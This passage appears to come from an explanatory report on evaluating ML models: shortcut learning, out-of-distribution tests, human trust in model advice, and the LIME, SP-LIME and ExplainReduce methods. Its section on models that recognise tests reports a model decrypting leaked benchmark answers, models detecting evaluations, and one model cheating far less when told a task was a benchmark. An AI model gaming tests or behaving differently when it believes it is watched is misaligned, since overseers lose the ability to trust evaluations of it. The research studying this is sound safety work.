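*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data can also cause a reversal when the data contain many nuisance features, which have no bearing on the label. A model can fit a wrong label by giving weight to these features. This barely affects accuracy while the features stay as they were in training, but can lower it a lot once they change. Shortcuts make the problem worse because models tend to rely on them instead of the more complex features that really do indicate the label. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier's error on shifted data must be large.

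### Test data from elsewhere

Developers can try to detect these failures by making the test data differ from the training data in the way that future data will. They hold out whole groups, such as every patient from one hospital, every article from one publisher or on one topic, or everything after a certain date, instead of splitting cases at random. In Miller and colleagues' study, the wildlife test photographs came only from cameras that had taken none of the training photographs, so the model couldn't benefit from recognising a familiar background.

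A split like this exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut changes from one side to the other. Splitting by date did not expose the house styles in Verma's fake-news corpus, and splitting by hospital would not expose a model that detects chest tubes. An external test set, which other people have collected for their own purposes, differs in many ways at once, so it is more likely to break a shortcut nobody has thought of, but a drop in accuracy is also harder to explain. The number of groups matters too, because ten thousand patients from one new hospital give a precise accuracy for that hospital but little information about the next one.

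In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined how well such tests work in question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. They used five popular models trained on the SQuAD dataset and others that they trained on it themselves. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to the question's own words, they compared each model's accuracy on held-out SQuAD questions that the shortcut can solve with its accuracy on those the shortcut can't. A large drop indicated heavy reliance on the shortcut.

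The researchers compared the resulting ranking of the models, from least to most reliant, with rankings by accuracy on other collections. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained one type of model on each collection separately and measured how far its accuracy fell on SQuAD questions where the shortcuts don't work.

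| Collection | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Relative loss of accuracy without shortcuts, after training on this collection |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | above 0.8 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | about 0.77 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ordinary held-out test) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ordinary held-out accuracy put about 85% of pairs of models in the same order as the shortcut ranking. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions did so for about 55%, barely better than chance, so a developer who switched to it for a tougher test would have learned less about these shortcuts. Even a fairly high rank correlation (τ) didn't guarantee that the top-ranked model was a good choice. The model that did best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could be 23% more dependent on shortcuts than the least dependent model.

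The last column suggests that the collections share many of SQuAD's shortcuts, since models trained on any of them lost accuracy when those shortcuts stopped working. If a shortcut still works in the new test, relying on it can raise a model's score there. But shared shortcuts don't explain which collections make good tests, because TriviaQA has the highest τ and one of the largest losses. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions make poor tests because of their unusual text formats, which may mainly test how well a model copes with the format. The study covers only shortcuts researchers already knew about, so a collection with a low τ might still expose others.

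### Benchmark contamination in language models

With language models, it is often unclear whether the test data were held out. Developers train these models on vast amounts of web text, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. Verma could count the duplicates in the fake-news corpus because all of it was public, but outsiders can rarely search the training text of a commercial language model.

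Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions about information that is hard to find online. According to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026), the benchmark's answers have leaked onto the public web in academic papers, blog posts and software discussions, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Answers obtained in these ways are scored as correct but provide no evidence that the model can find obscure information. Removing the benchmark from the training text would not have prevented this.

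The natural remedy, as with ImageNet, is to build a new test set, but a drop in scores again has two possible explanations. The old questions may have leaked into the training text, or the new ones may be harder. Testing an older model whose training text predates the benchmark can help to distinguish these explanations, because memorised answers can't have inflated its score on the old questions.

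### Models that recognise tests

Using test results to predict performance in use assumes that the model treats a case the same way in both settings. An ordinary image classifier does, because its output depends only on the image. A language model may not, because test inputs often contain hints that they are tests, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously easy opportunity to cheat. The model's behaviour can depend on these hints, which are common in test cases but rare in use.

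This matters most for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by respecting a restriction that gets in the way of its task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee these models are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

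A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but says little about how much this changes its behaviour, or in which direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal numbers of six models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. These models therefore carry some information about whether a prompt is a test, but they may not act on it.

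If models do act on detecting that they are being tested, the test can overstate or understate how well they behave in actual use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Experiments have found effects of different sizes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a model's saying that it is being tested has little effect on what it does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the behaviour of six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant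 difference, but telling it what the test was for did, improving its results if the stated purpose was right and worsening them if it was wrong.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in the opposite direction. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. A developer whose test contained such a line would have underestimated the cheating rate nearly fivefold. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It also doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured as well as saying that there was one.

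A test can still be representative when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If users really do make an odd request, it will also look like a test in use, so the model's behaviour in the test remains a fair sample. An artificial environment raises suspicion that would not arise in use, so the model's behaviour there may be unrepresentative.

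Developers can reduce this second kind of suspicion by building tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each one and has the new model continue from there. These tests resemble how people used the older model, but users may ask a more capable one to do things that nobody had tried before.

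## What does people's trust in a model depend on?

People who use a model rarely see how its developers tested it. They may get a stated accuracy, a confidence score or an explanation, and over time they see how well the model does on their own cases. Researchers have run experiments on how much each of these affects trust, and whether it helps people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

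### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure people's trust in a model is to ask them about it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had people rate their trust from 1 ("I didn't trust it at all") to 10 ("I fully trust it"). Other researchers use a questionnaire with 19 statements about qualities such as the system's reliability and predictability.

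People don't always act on the trust they report, so researchers also measure reliance. In a typical experiment, a participant makes a prediction, sees the model's prediction and then gives a final answer. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the model's prediction. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the model's prediction.

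Neither fraction accounts for whether the model was right. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) therefore also uses two measures of appropriate reliance. Relative positive AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice. Relative positive self-reliance is how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong.

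Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 20 cases with two possible answers, and the model is right on 16. Each disagrees with the model on eight cases, six of which the model gets right. Each switches to the model's answer four times, but Ana does so only when the model is right, while Ben does so twice when it is right and twice when it is wrong.

| | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Follows correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Final accuracy |
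|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 50% | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 80% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 2 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 60% |
| Someone who always follows the model | 100% | 100% | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 80% |

Ana and Ben score the same on agreement and switching, although her final answers are much better. Someone who switched on exactly the right six cases would reach 90%, more than either the model or Ana.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

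Yin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated held-out accuracy affects people's trust in it, and whether it still does after they have seen the model at work. In the first experiment, 1,994 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, considered 40 real speed dates. For each one, they read a profile of one dater, including how that dater rated the other person, and predicted whether the dater would want to meet the other person again. Then they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

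Four groups read that the model's accuracy on a large set of earlier daters was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and a fifth group read nothing about it. The groups saw the same predictions and differed only in what they read about accuracy. After 20 cases, each participant saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%, and then did the other 20.

Before the summary, people followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher. Yin and colleagues measured this effect with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between people that the stated accuracy accounts for. It was 0.061 for the switch fraction, 0.036 for the agreement fraction and 0.049 for self-reported trust. After the summary, these values fell to 0.014, 0.007 and 0.008, though the effects were still statistically significant.

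People's reliance on the model did not rise steadily with its stated accuracy. Before the summary, those who had read that the accuracy was 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no figure, and those who had read 90% behaved much like those who had read 95%. According to He and colleagues' account of these results, people agreed with about 75% of the predictions when they had no figure, and with only about 80% when the figure was 90% or 95%. Paying some participants a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

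Agreement with the model rose in every group after the summary, even among people who had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95% and had just learned that it got 80% right. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compare the model's observed accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model on the first 20 cases, so nearly everyone learned from the summary that the model had done better than they had. The researchers also looked at people whose own accuracy was above the stated figure but below 80%. If these people had been comparing themselves with the stated figure, they should have relied on the model less after the summary, but on average they switched to its answers more often.

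Earlier experiments on "algorithm aversion" found that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicts better than humans do. The speed-dating participants saw the model's total next to their own but not its individual mistakes, which may be why they came to rely on it more instead.

A second experiment, with 757 new participants, tested stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. Some participants learned that the model had got all of the first 20 cases right, and others that it had got 11 right (55%). The stated accuracy still had a clear effect on switching among participants who learned of the perfect score. Among those who learned of the 55% score, the effect was clear beforehand but no longer detectable afterwards (*p* = 0.515).

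In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw a model score 55%, 80% or 100%. All participants then saw the same predictions for the last 20 cases, so the researchers could compare the three groups directly. Higher observed accuracy made people follow the model more, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy again had an effect, even among people who had seen the model score 55%.

Yin and colleagues suspect that the effect came back because the gap between the stated figures was wider, at 40 points instead of 30. A larger difference between groups is easier to distinguish from chance, and the groups were no larger than before. But the *p* of 0.515 in the second experiment means that the difference in switching was only about 0.65 standard errors. If it had grown in proportion to the gap, it would have been about 0.87, well short of the 1.96 that researchers normally require.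 The second experiment may have missed a real effect by chance. Or 50% may have put people off when 60% did not, because 50% is no better than guessing between two answers. The predictions after the summary were also better in the third experiment, with 80% of them right instead of 55%. No experiment separated these explanations.

It is reasonable to disregard a claimed accuracy of 90% after seeing a model get only 11 of 20 predictions right. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would do that badly in fewer than one in 10,000 random samples of 20 cases. Sixteen correct out of 20 is much weaker evidence against the claim, because its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which includes 90%. In that case, the held-out score should still influence how much people trust the model. Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly reject an accurate model because of a few early errors. But observed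 cases come from the setting where people use the model, so even a few can expose a failure that a large held-out test missed.

### Confidence scores and analogies

A stated accuracy describes the model as a whole, but many models can also give a confidence score for each prediction. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added these scores. Half of the groups saw only scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the others saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. Stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and observed accuracy on the first 20 cases was 55% or 95%. After each case, participants also estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be correct.

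The table shows how much each factor mattered after participants had learned the observed accuracy. The numbers are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

| Measure | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | no clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
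| Switch fraction | no clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | no clear effect | 0.10 (may be zero) | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people believe the predictions more without making them follow the model more. Rechkemmer and Yin offer two possible reasons. Participants gave their belief as a number between 0 and 1 just after seeing a confidence score on the same scale, so they may have used the score as a starting point. People may also switch to the model's answer only when their belief in the model passes a threshold. For example, someone who needs to be 70% sure of the model won't switch if their belief rises from 55% to 62%.

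Each participant saw either only low confidence scores or only high ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can use confidence to choose which predictions to follow. He et al. cite an earlier study in which people switched more often to predictions with high confidence scores.

He et al. investigated whether people use accuracy figures poorly because they don't understand them. In their main study, 281 people decided on ten loan applications with advice from a system that was right on seven. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read both the accuracy figure and an analogy for it, such as that 75% is about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast.

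Neither the figure nor the analogies had a detectable effect on reliance. Final decisions were 54% accurate with the advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy. In a follow-up study of 248 people, reliance was about the same for all three analogies, although participants knew far more about weather forecasts than about the punctuality of French trains.

Participants would have been right 70% of the time if they had always followed the system's advice. He and colleagues think people relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own skill, but they did not ask participants to rate that skill. Some participants' comments suggest that the analogies drew attention to the chance of error. For example, one pointed out that even experts can't be sure about the weather. The 75% figure had no effect, which is consistent with the first speed-dating experiment, where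 a stated 70% made little difference compared with no figure.

### Sensible explanations and true explanations

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had 60 students review the output of a simulated classifier that labelled 40 pictures as cats or dogs. The classifier was right on either 70% or 95% of them. The researchers drew the explanations by hand, as highlights on the pictures. Some students saw highlights on telling features such as eyes and ears, others on the background or indistinct patches of fur, and the rest saw no explanation. The students then predicted whether the classifier would be right on each of 50 new pictures.

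Students who had seen the senseless highlights expected the classifier to make more mistakes than they had observed. Students who had seen sensible highlights did not expect fewer mistakes than students who had seen no explanation did. With only about ten students in each combination of accuracy and explanation, the study could have missed a small benefit.

Whether the students were wrong to lower their estimates depends on what the estimates are for. For predicting accuracy on the new pictures, the 40 results they had already seen were the better guide, because the new pictures were of the same kind. But a real classifier that relied on the background, like the one that recognised wolves by snow, could fail on other pictures, and accurate explanations of it would look senseless. Nourani and colleagues therefore distinguish how meaningful an explanation is to people from how accurately it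 represents the model.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied explanation fidelity directly. They used three classifiers that label tweets as offensive or not, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The last was trained on reversed labels. The faithful explanations highlighted the four words that mattered most to the classifier, and the unfaithful ones highlighted four random words. As a check, the researchers kept only the highlighted words and ran the 97% classifier again. It gave the same answer for 98% of tweets with the words from the faithful explanations and for 74% with the random words.

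The researchers kept data from 286 participants, who labelled 15 tweets alone and then again with a classifier's help. The table shows participants' average self-reported trust on a five-point scale and how often they gave up a correct answer to match a wrong prediction, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Classifier accuracy | Explanation | Self-reported trust | Correct answers given up |
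|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random words | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy had the largest effect on self-reported trust, and none of the explanations increased that trust. With the 97% classifier, people who saw faithful explanations reported less trust than those who saw none, yet they gave up correct answers far more often. This comparison is uncertain because that classifier made at most about one mistake in 15 tweets and each condition had only about 30 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous. Still, a questionnaire alone would not have revealed that a faithful explanation might make people more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

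### Do explanations raise trust or improve it?

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found an average correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). They call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they use.

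The studies' results also vary widely around the average. About 78% of this variation is due to something other than chance, and the spread implies that the true correlation in most settings is between 0 and 0.4. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the analysis shows that explanations are associated with more trust, but not whether the systems deserved it.

More recent experiments have tested whether people trust the right outputs. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave 306 people a loan-approval task with several kinds of explanation, including a global one that showed how each feature affects predictions in general. Some participants explored the explanations on a dashboard, and others used a conversational assistant. The assistant brought limited gains in understanding and trust, but both groups relied on the system too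 much, and a version of the assistant powered by a large language model increased this overreliance. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) examined what happens when people can't check an answer for themselves. They recruited high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

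Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated while working on the problem), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The table's figure for the share of wrong answers that people accepted was calculated from the paper's other figures.

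| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.1% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

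Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. Compared with showing no explanation, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, but acceptance of right answers by 14. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which gave them little basis for judging an answer on its own.

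False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. A person who accepted every prediction would have a false trust of 50% in this experiment, but 6% with a model that was right 94% of the time. False trust is therefore a poor measure for comparing studies of different models.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Relying more on a model can help people even if they can't tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the model is right with probability *m*, the person is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the model is

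*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)].

This is more than one half whenever *m* is greater than *h*. If the model is right 80% of the time and the person 60%, the model is right in about 73% of their disagreements, and always following it raises the person's accuracy from 60% to 80%. If the model relies on a shortcut that stops working, and its accuracy in use drops to 50%, it will be right in only 40% of disagreements, and always following it will lower the person's accuracy from 60% to 50%. An explanation that only makes people follow the model more often is useful in the first case and harmful in the second.

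People's trust is better placed when their acceptance of right predictions rises more than their acceptance of wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2. Arguments for and against raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 6. Both led to the same share of correct judgements, but the two-sided arguments would be preferable where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Each acceptance rate is based on fewer than 100 judgements, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

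People's trust probably depends more on whether they can check the output than on the format of the explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues' participants could read each tweet and judge it themselves, and they gave the 3% classifier low trust whatever explanation they saw. Most of the exam problems were too hard for participants to check this way, and even those who saw arguments on both sides accepted 47% of the wrong answers.

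## How is a small set of explained predictions chosen to represent a model?

An algorithm can choose a small, representative set of explained predictions. SP-LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, chooses predictions whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible. Seppäläinen and colleagues' ExplainReduce chooses explanations that also predict the model's outputs for other cases. Both methods need many local explanations to choose from, which SP-LIME gets from LIME.

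### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is model-agnostic because it works with any model that it can run on new inputs. It explains a prediction in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are the words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model itself may use something unreadable, such as a long list of numbers for each word.
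2. Make thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. In a photograph, LIME turns the removed patches grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output, such as the probability of "spam".
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original, so that copies with little removed count most.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which parts are present, using no more than *K* parts. The coefficients of those parts are the explanation.

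If *x* is the original input and *z* is an altered copy, the closeness weight is exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²). *D* is a measure of distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²,

where the sum runs over all the copies, *f*(*z*) is the model's output, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros for the parts that are present and absent. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects *K* parts with a method called the lasso, which shrinks the coefficients of less useful parts to zero. It then fits the coefficients of the selected parts by least squares.

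Suppose a spam filter gives a message a 90% probability of being spam if it contains "free", "prize" or both, and 10% if it contains neither. The four possible copies of the two-word message "free prize" then have outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If all four count equally, the best linear model gives each word a coefficient of 0.40. If *D* is the number of words removed, and σ is set so that a copy missing one word counts half as much as the full message, a copy missing both counts one-sixteenth as much and each coefficient falls to about 0.11. The words therefore look about 3.5 times as important under equal weighting, even though the filter is the same.

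Neither explanation is quite right, because a linear model can't represent "either word is enough". The version with equal weights predicts a 110% probability of spam for the full message. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. If a model labels all sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the model is responding to the colour of the whole picture.

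*Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that σ is hard to set when there are many features, and that two runs of LIME on the same prediction can give different explanations because LIME alters the inputs randomly. Its usual way of altering inputs also ignores connections between features, so it might test a loan model on somebody with a high salary and no income tax. These faults matter less for some models. In a test on two kinds of simple model, LIME found more than 90% of the features that the models used.

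### How SP-LIME chooses which explanations to show

SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick") starts by running LIME on every case in a dataset. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes this as a major challenge because of the computation required. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one by a large image classifier. At that rate, explaining 1,000 images would take about a week.

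SP-LIME puts the results in a matrix *W*, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of feature *j*'s coefficient in the explanation of case *i*, ignoring its sign, and is zero if the explanation doesn't include the feature. The importance of a feature is the square root of its column's sum:

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ).

Because of the square root, a feature that appears in 100 explanations is only ten times as important as one that appears in a single explanation with the same coefficient.

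The user sets a budget *B*, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and SP-LIME searches for the set of *B* explanations with the highest feature coverage. A set's feature coverage is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations, with each feature counted once.

Checking every possible set is impractical because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 cases from 1,000. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best set quickly. SP-LIME therefore uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage the most until the set reaches its size limit.

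An example based on one in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper has five documents, five features and a budget of two. Every coefficient is 1. Feature f2 appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3 ≈ 1.73. Feature f3 appears in two, so its importance is √2 ≈ 1.41. The other three features each have an importance of 1.

| Document | Features in its explanation | Coverage added in round 1 | Coverage added in round 2 |
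|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1, f2 | 2.73 | 1 |
| 2 | f2, f3 | 3.15 | already chosen |
| 3 | f2 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 4 | f3 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 5 | f4, f5 | 2 | 2 |

SP-LIME chooses document 2 first. Document 1 had the second-highest score in round 1, but the user has now seen f2, so document 1 would add only f1. SP-LIME instead chooses document 5, which adds two new features. The pair covers 5.15 of the 6.15 total importance, or about 84%, and no other pair covers more.

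Even the best possible selection never shows the user f1, which could be a rare shortcut, such as a patient ID that decides the prediction for one document in five. A budget of three would have shown f1 here, but rare features rank much lower in a large dataset. In one collection of newsgroup posts that Ribeiro and colleagues used, the header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them from the atheism group. If the word had a coefficient of 1 in 220 out of 1,000 explanations, its importance would be about 14.8. A shortcut with the same coefficient in only four explanations would have an importance of 2. SP-LIME would probably show the common shortcut early, but it would show the rare one only if the same explanation contained other important features or the budget was large.

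Other formulas for importance treat rare features differently. *NormLime* (2019) scores a feature by its relative importance within the local explanations that use it, so a feature doesn't get a low score just for being rare. No one formula is clearly best. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) cites a comparison in which one way of combining local explanations worked best for models with two categories and another worked best for models with more.

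### What the coverage guarantee means

The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best set, but its set always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best feature coverage possible with the same number of explanations. This follows from diminishing returns, or submodularity. Features the user has already seen add nothing, so an explanation never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it.

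Let *C*\* be the best coverage that *B* explanations can reach, and *C* the coverage so far. Adding all *B* explanations from the best set would close the gap *C*\* − *C*. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/*B* of the gap alone. The greedy algorithm chooses the explanation that adds the most coverage, so each round leaves at most 1 − 1/*B* of the gap. After *B* rounds, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*B*)^*B* × *C*\*, which is always less than *C*\*/e, so the algorithm reaches more than 63% of the best coverage. This guarantee rises to 67% for five explanations and 75% for two.

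This guarantee only compares SP-LIME's selection with other selections of the same size. If the best ten explanations cover only 40% of the total importance, ten that cover 27% satisfy the guarantee. SP-LIME also calculates coverage from LIME's coefficients without checking them against the model. If LIME attributes a prediction to a word that the model ignored, SP-LIME counts that word as covered, so a selection can reach 100% coverage while misrepresenting the model. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the user will see any particular flaw, as f1 shows. Ribeiro and colleagues found that SP-LIME's selections helped people more than random ones, but that is an experimental result about particular models and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

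A feature counts as covered as soon as one explanation includes it, but even if every explanation is accurate, the model may treat that feature differently on other inputs. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example from a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one explanation, a feature-attribution method called SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score close to zero. A reader could easily conclude that the model gives a lot of weight to strongly positive words and ignores words like "for".

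Zhou and colleagues turned both conclusions into rules they could test on other sentences. The first rule, that words more positive than "memorable" score between 0.48 and 1, was correct only 3.1% of the time. To make it correct about 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which is too wide to be much use. The second rule, that common function words score between −0.05 and 0.05, was correct 64% of the time.

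They measure such rules by coverage, the share of words a rule applies to; validity, how often it is correct; and sharpness, how narrow its range is compared with the scores that words usually get. The original rule about positive words had a sharpness of 99.8%, but it covered only 1.6% of words and was nearly always wrong about those. SP-LIME measures feature coverage but has no measure equivalent to validity.

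### Features that differ from case to case

SP-LIME's matrix makes sense only if a column means the same thing in every row. This holds when the columns are words but not when they are patches of a photograph, since the seventh patch might be an ear in one picture and snow in another. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to select images, and later researchers have instead clustered image explanations that look alike.

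*L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in recordings such as heartbeats and engine noise, where a peak or a rise rarely occurs at exactly the same moment twice. It groups similar events from different recordings, treats each group as a feature, and then applies SP-LIME's importance formula and greedy selection. On six datasets and two types of neural network, the selected explanations matched the model's behaviour near the cases they explained with an average R² between about 0.50 and 0.83. Explanations that cover the important events can therefore still miss a good deal of what the model does.

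Mekonnen and colleagues found that these averages hardly changed when they merged events into fewer, larger groups, and concluded that merging does not make the explanation less faithful. But the averages measure how well the local explanations fit before merging. Merging affects them only by changing which cases the algorithm selects, so stable averages are weak evidence that the merged explanation is accurate.

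### How ExplainReduce chooses explanations that work for other cases

A linear model that LIME fits around one case may also predict the complex model's outputs well for many similar cases. ExplainReduce looks for a few local explanations that together can do this for most of the data. Seppäläinen and colleagues designed it to work with any local explanation that can make predictions, such as linear models and if-then rules.

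The selection starts with a loss matrix *L*, where *L*ᵢⱼ is the error that explanation *i* makes when it predicts the complex model's output for case *j*. An explanation covers a case if this error is at most a tolerance ε. The case coverage of a set of explanations is the share of cases that at least one of them covers.

ExplainReduce can choose *k* explanations with any of three objectives. Maximum coverage aims to cover as many cases as possible. Minimum loss aims for the lowest average error when each case uses the best explanation in the set. The balanced objective gives weight λ to coverage and 1 − λ to the proportional reduction in error from some starting level. Seppäläinen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and found that its value hardly affected the results.

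Suppose two explanations predict a model's rent estimates for five flats, the tolerance is 100 euros, and the user wants only one explanation. The table shows the errors in euros.

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 | Flat 4 | Flat 5 | Case coverage | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 500 | 80% | 172 |
| Explanation B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 120 | 150 | 60% | 60 |

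Maximizing coverage selects A, although A is badly wrong about the fifth flat. Minimizing loss selects B, and so does the balanced objective. With a starting error of 200 euros, the balanced score is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 28/200 = 0.47 for A and 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 140/200 = 0.65 for B.

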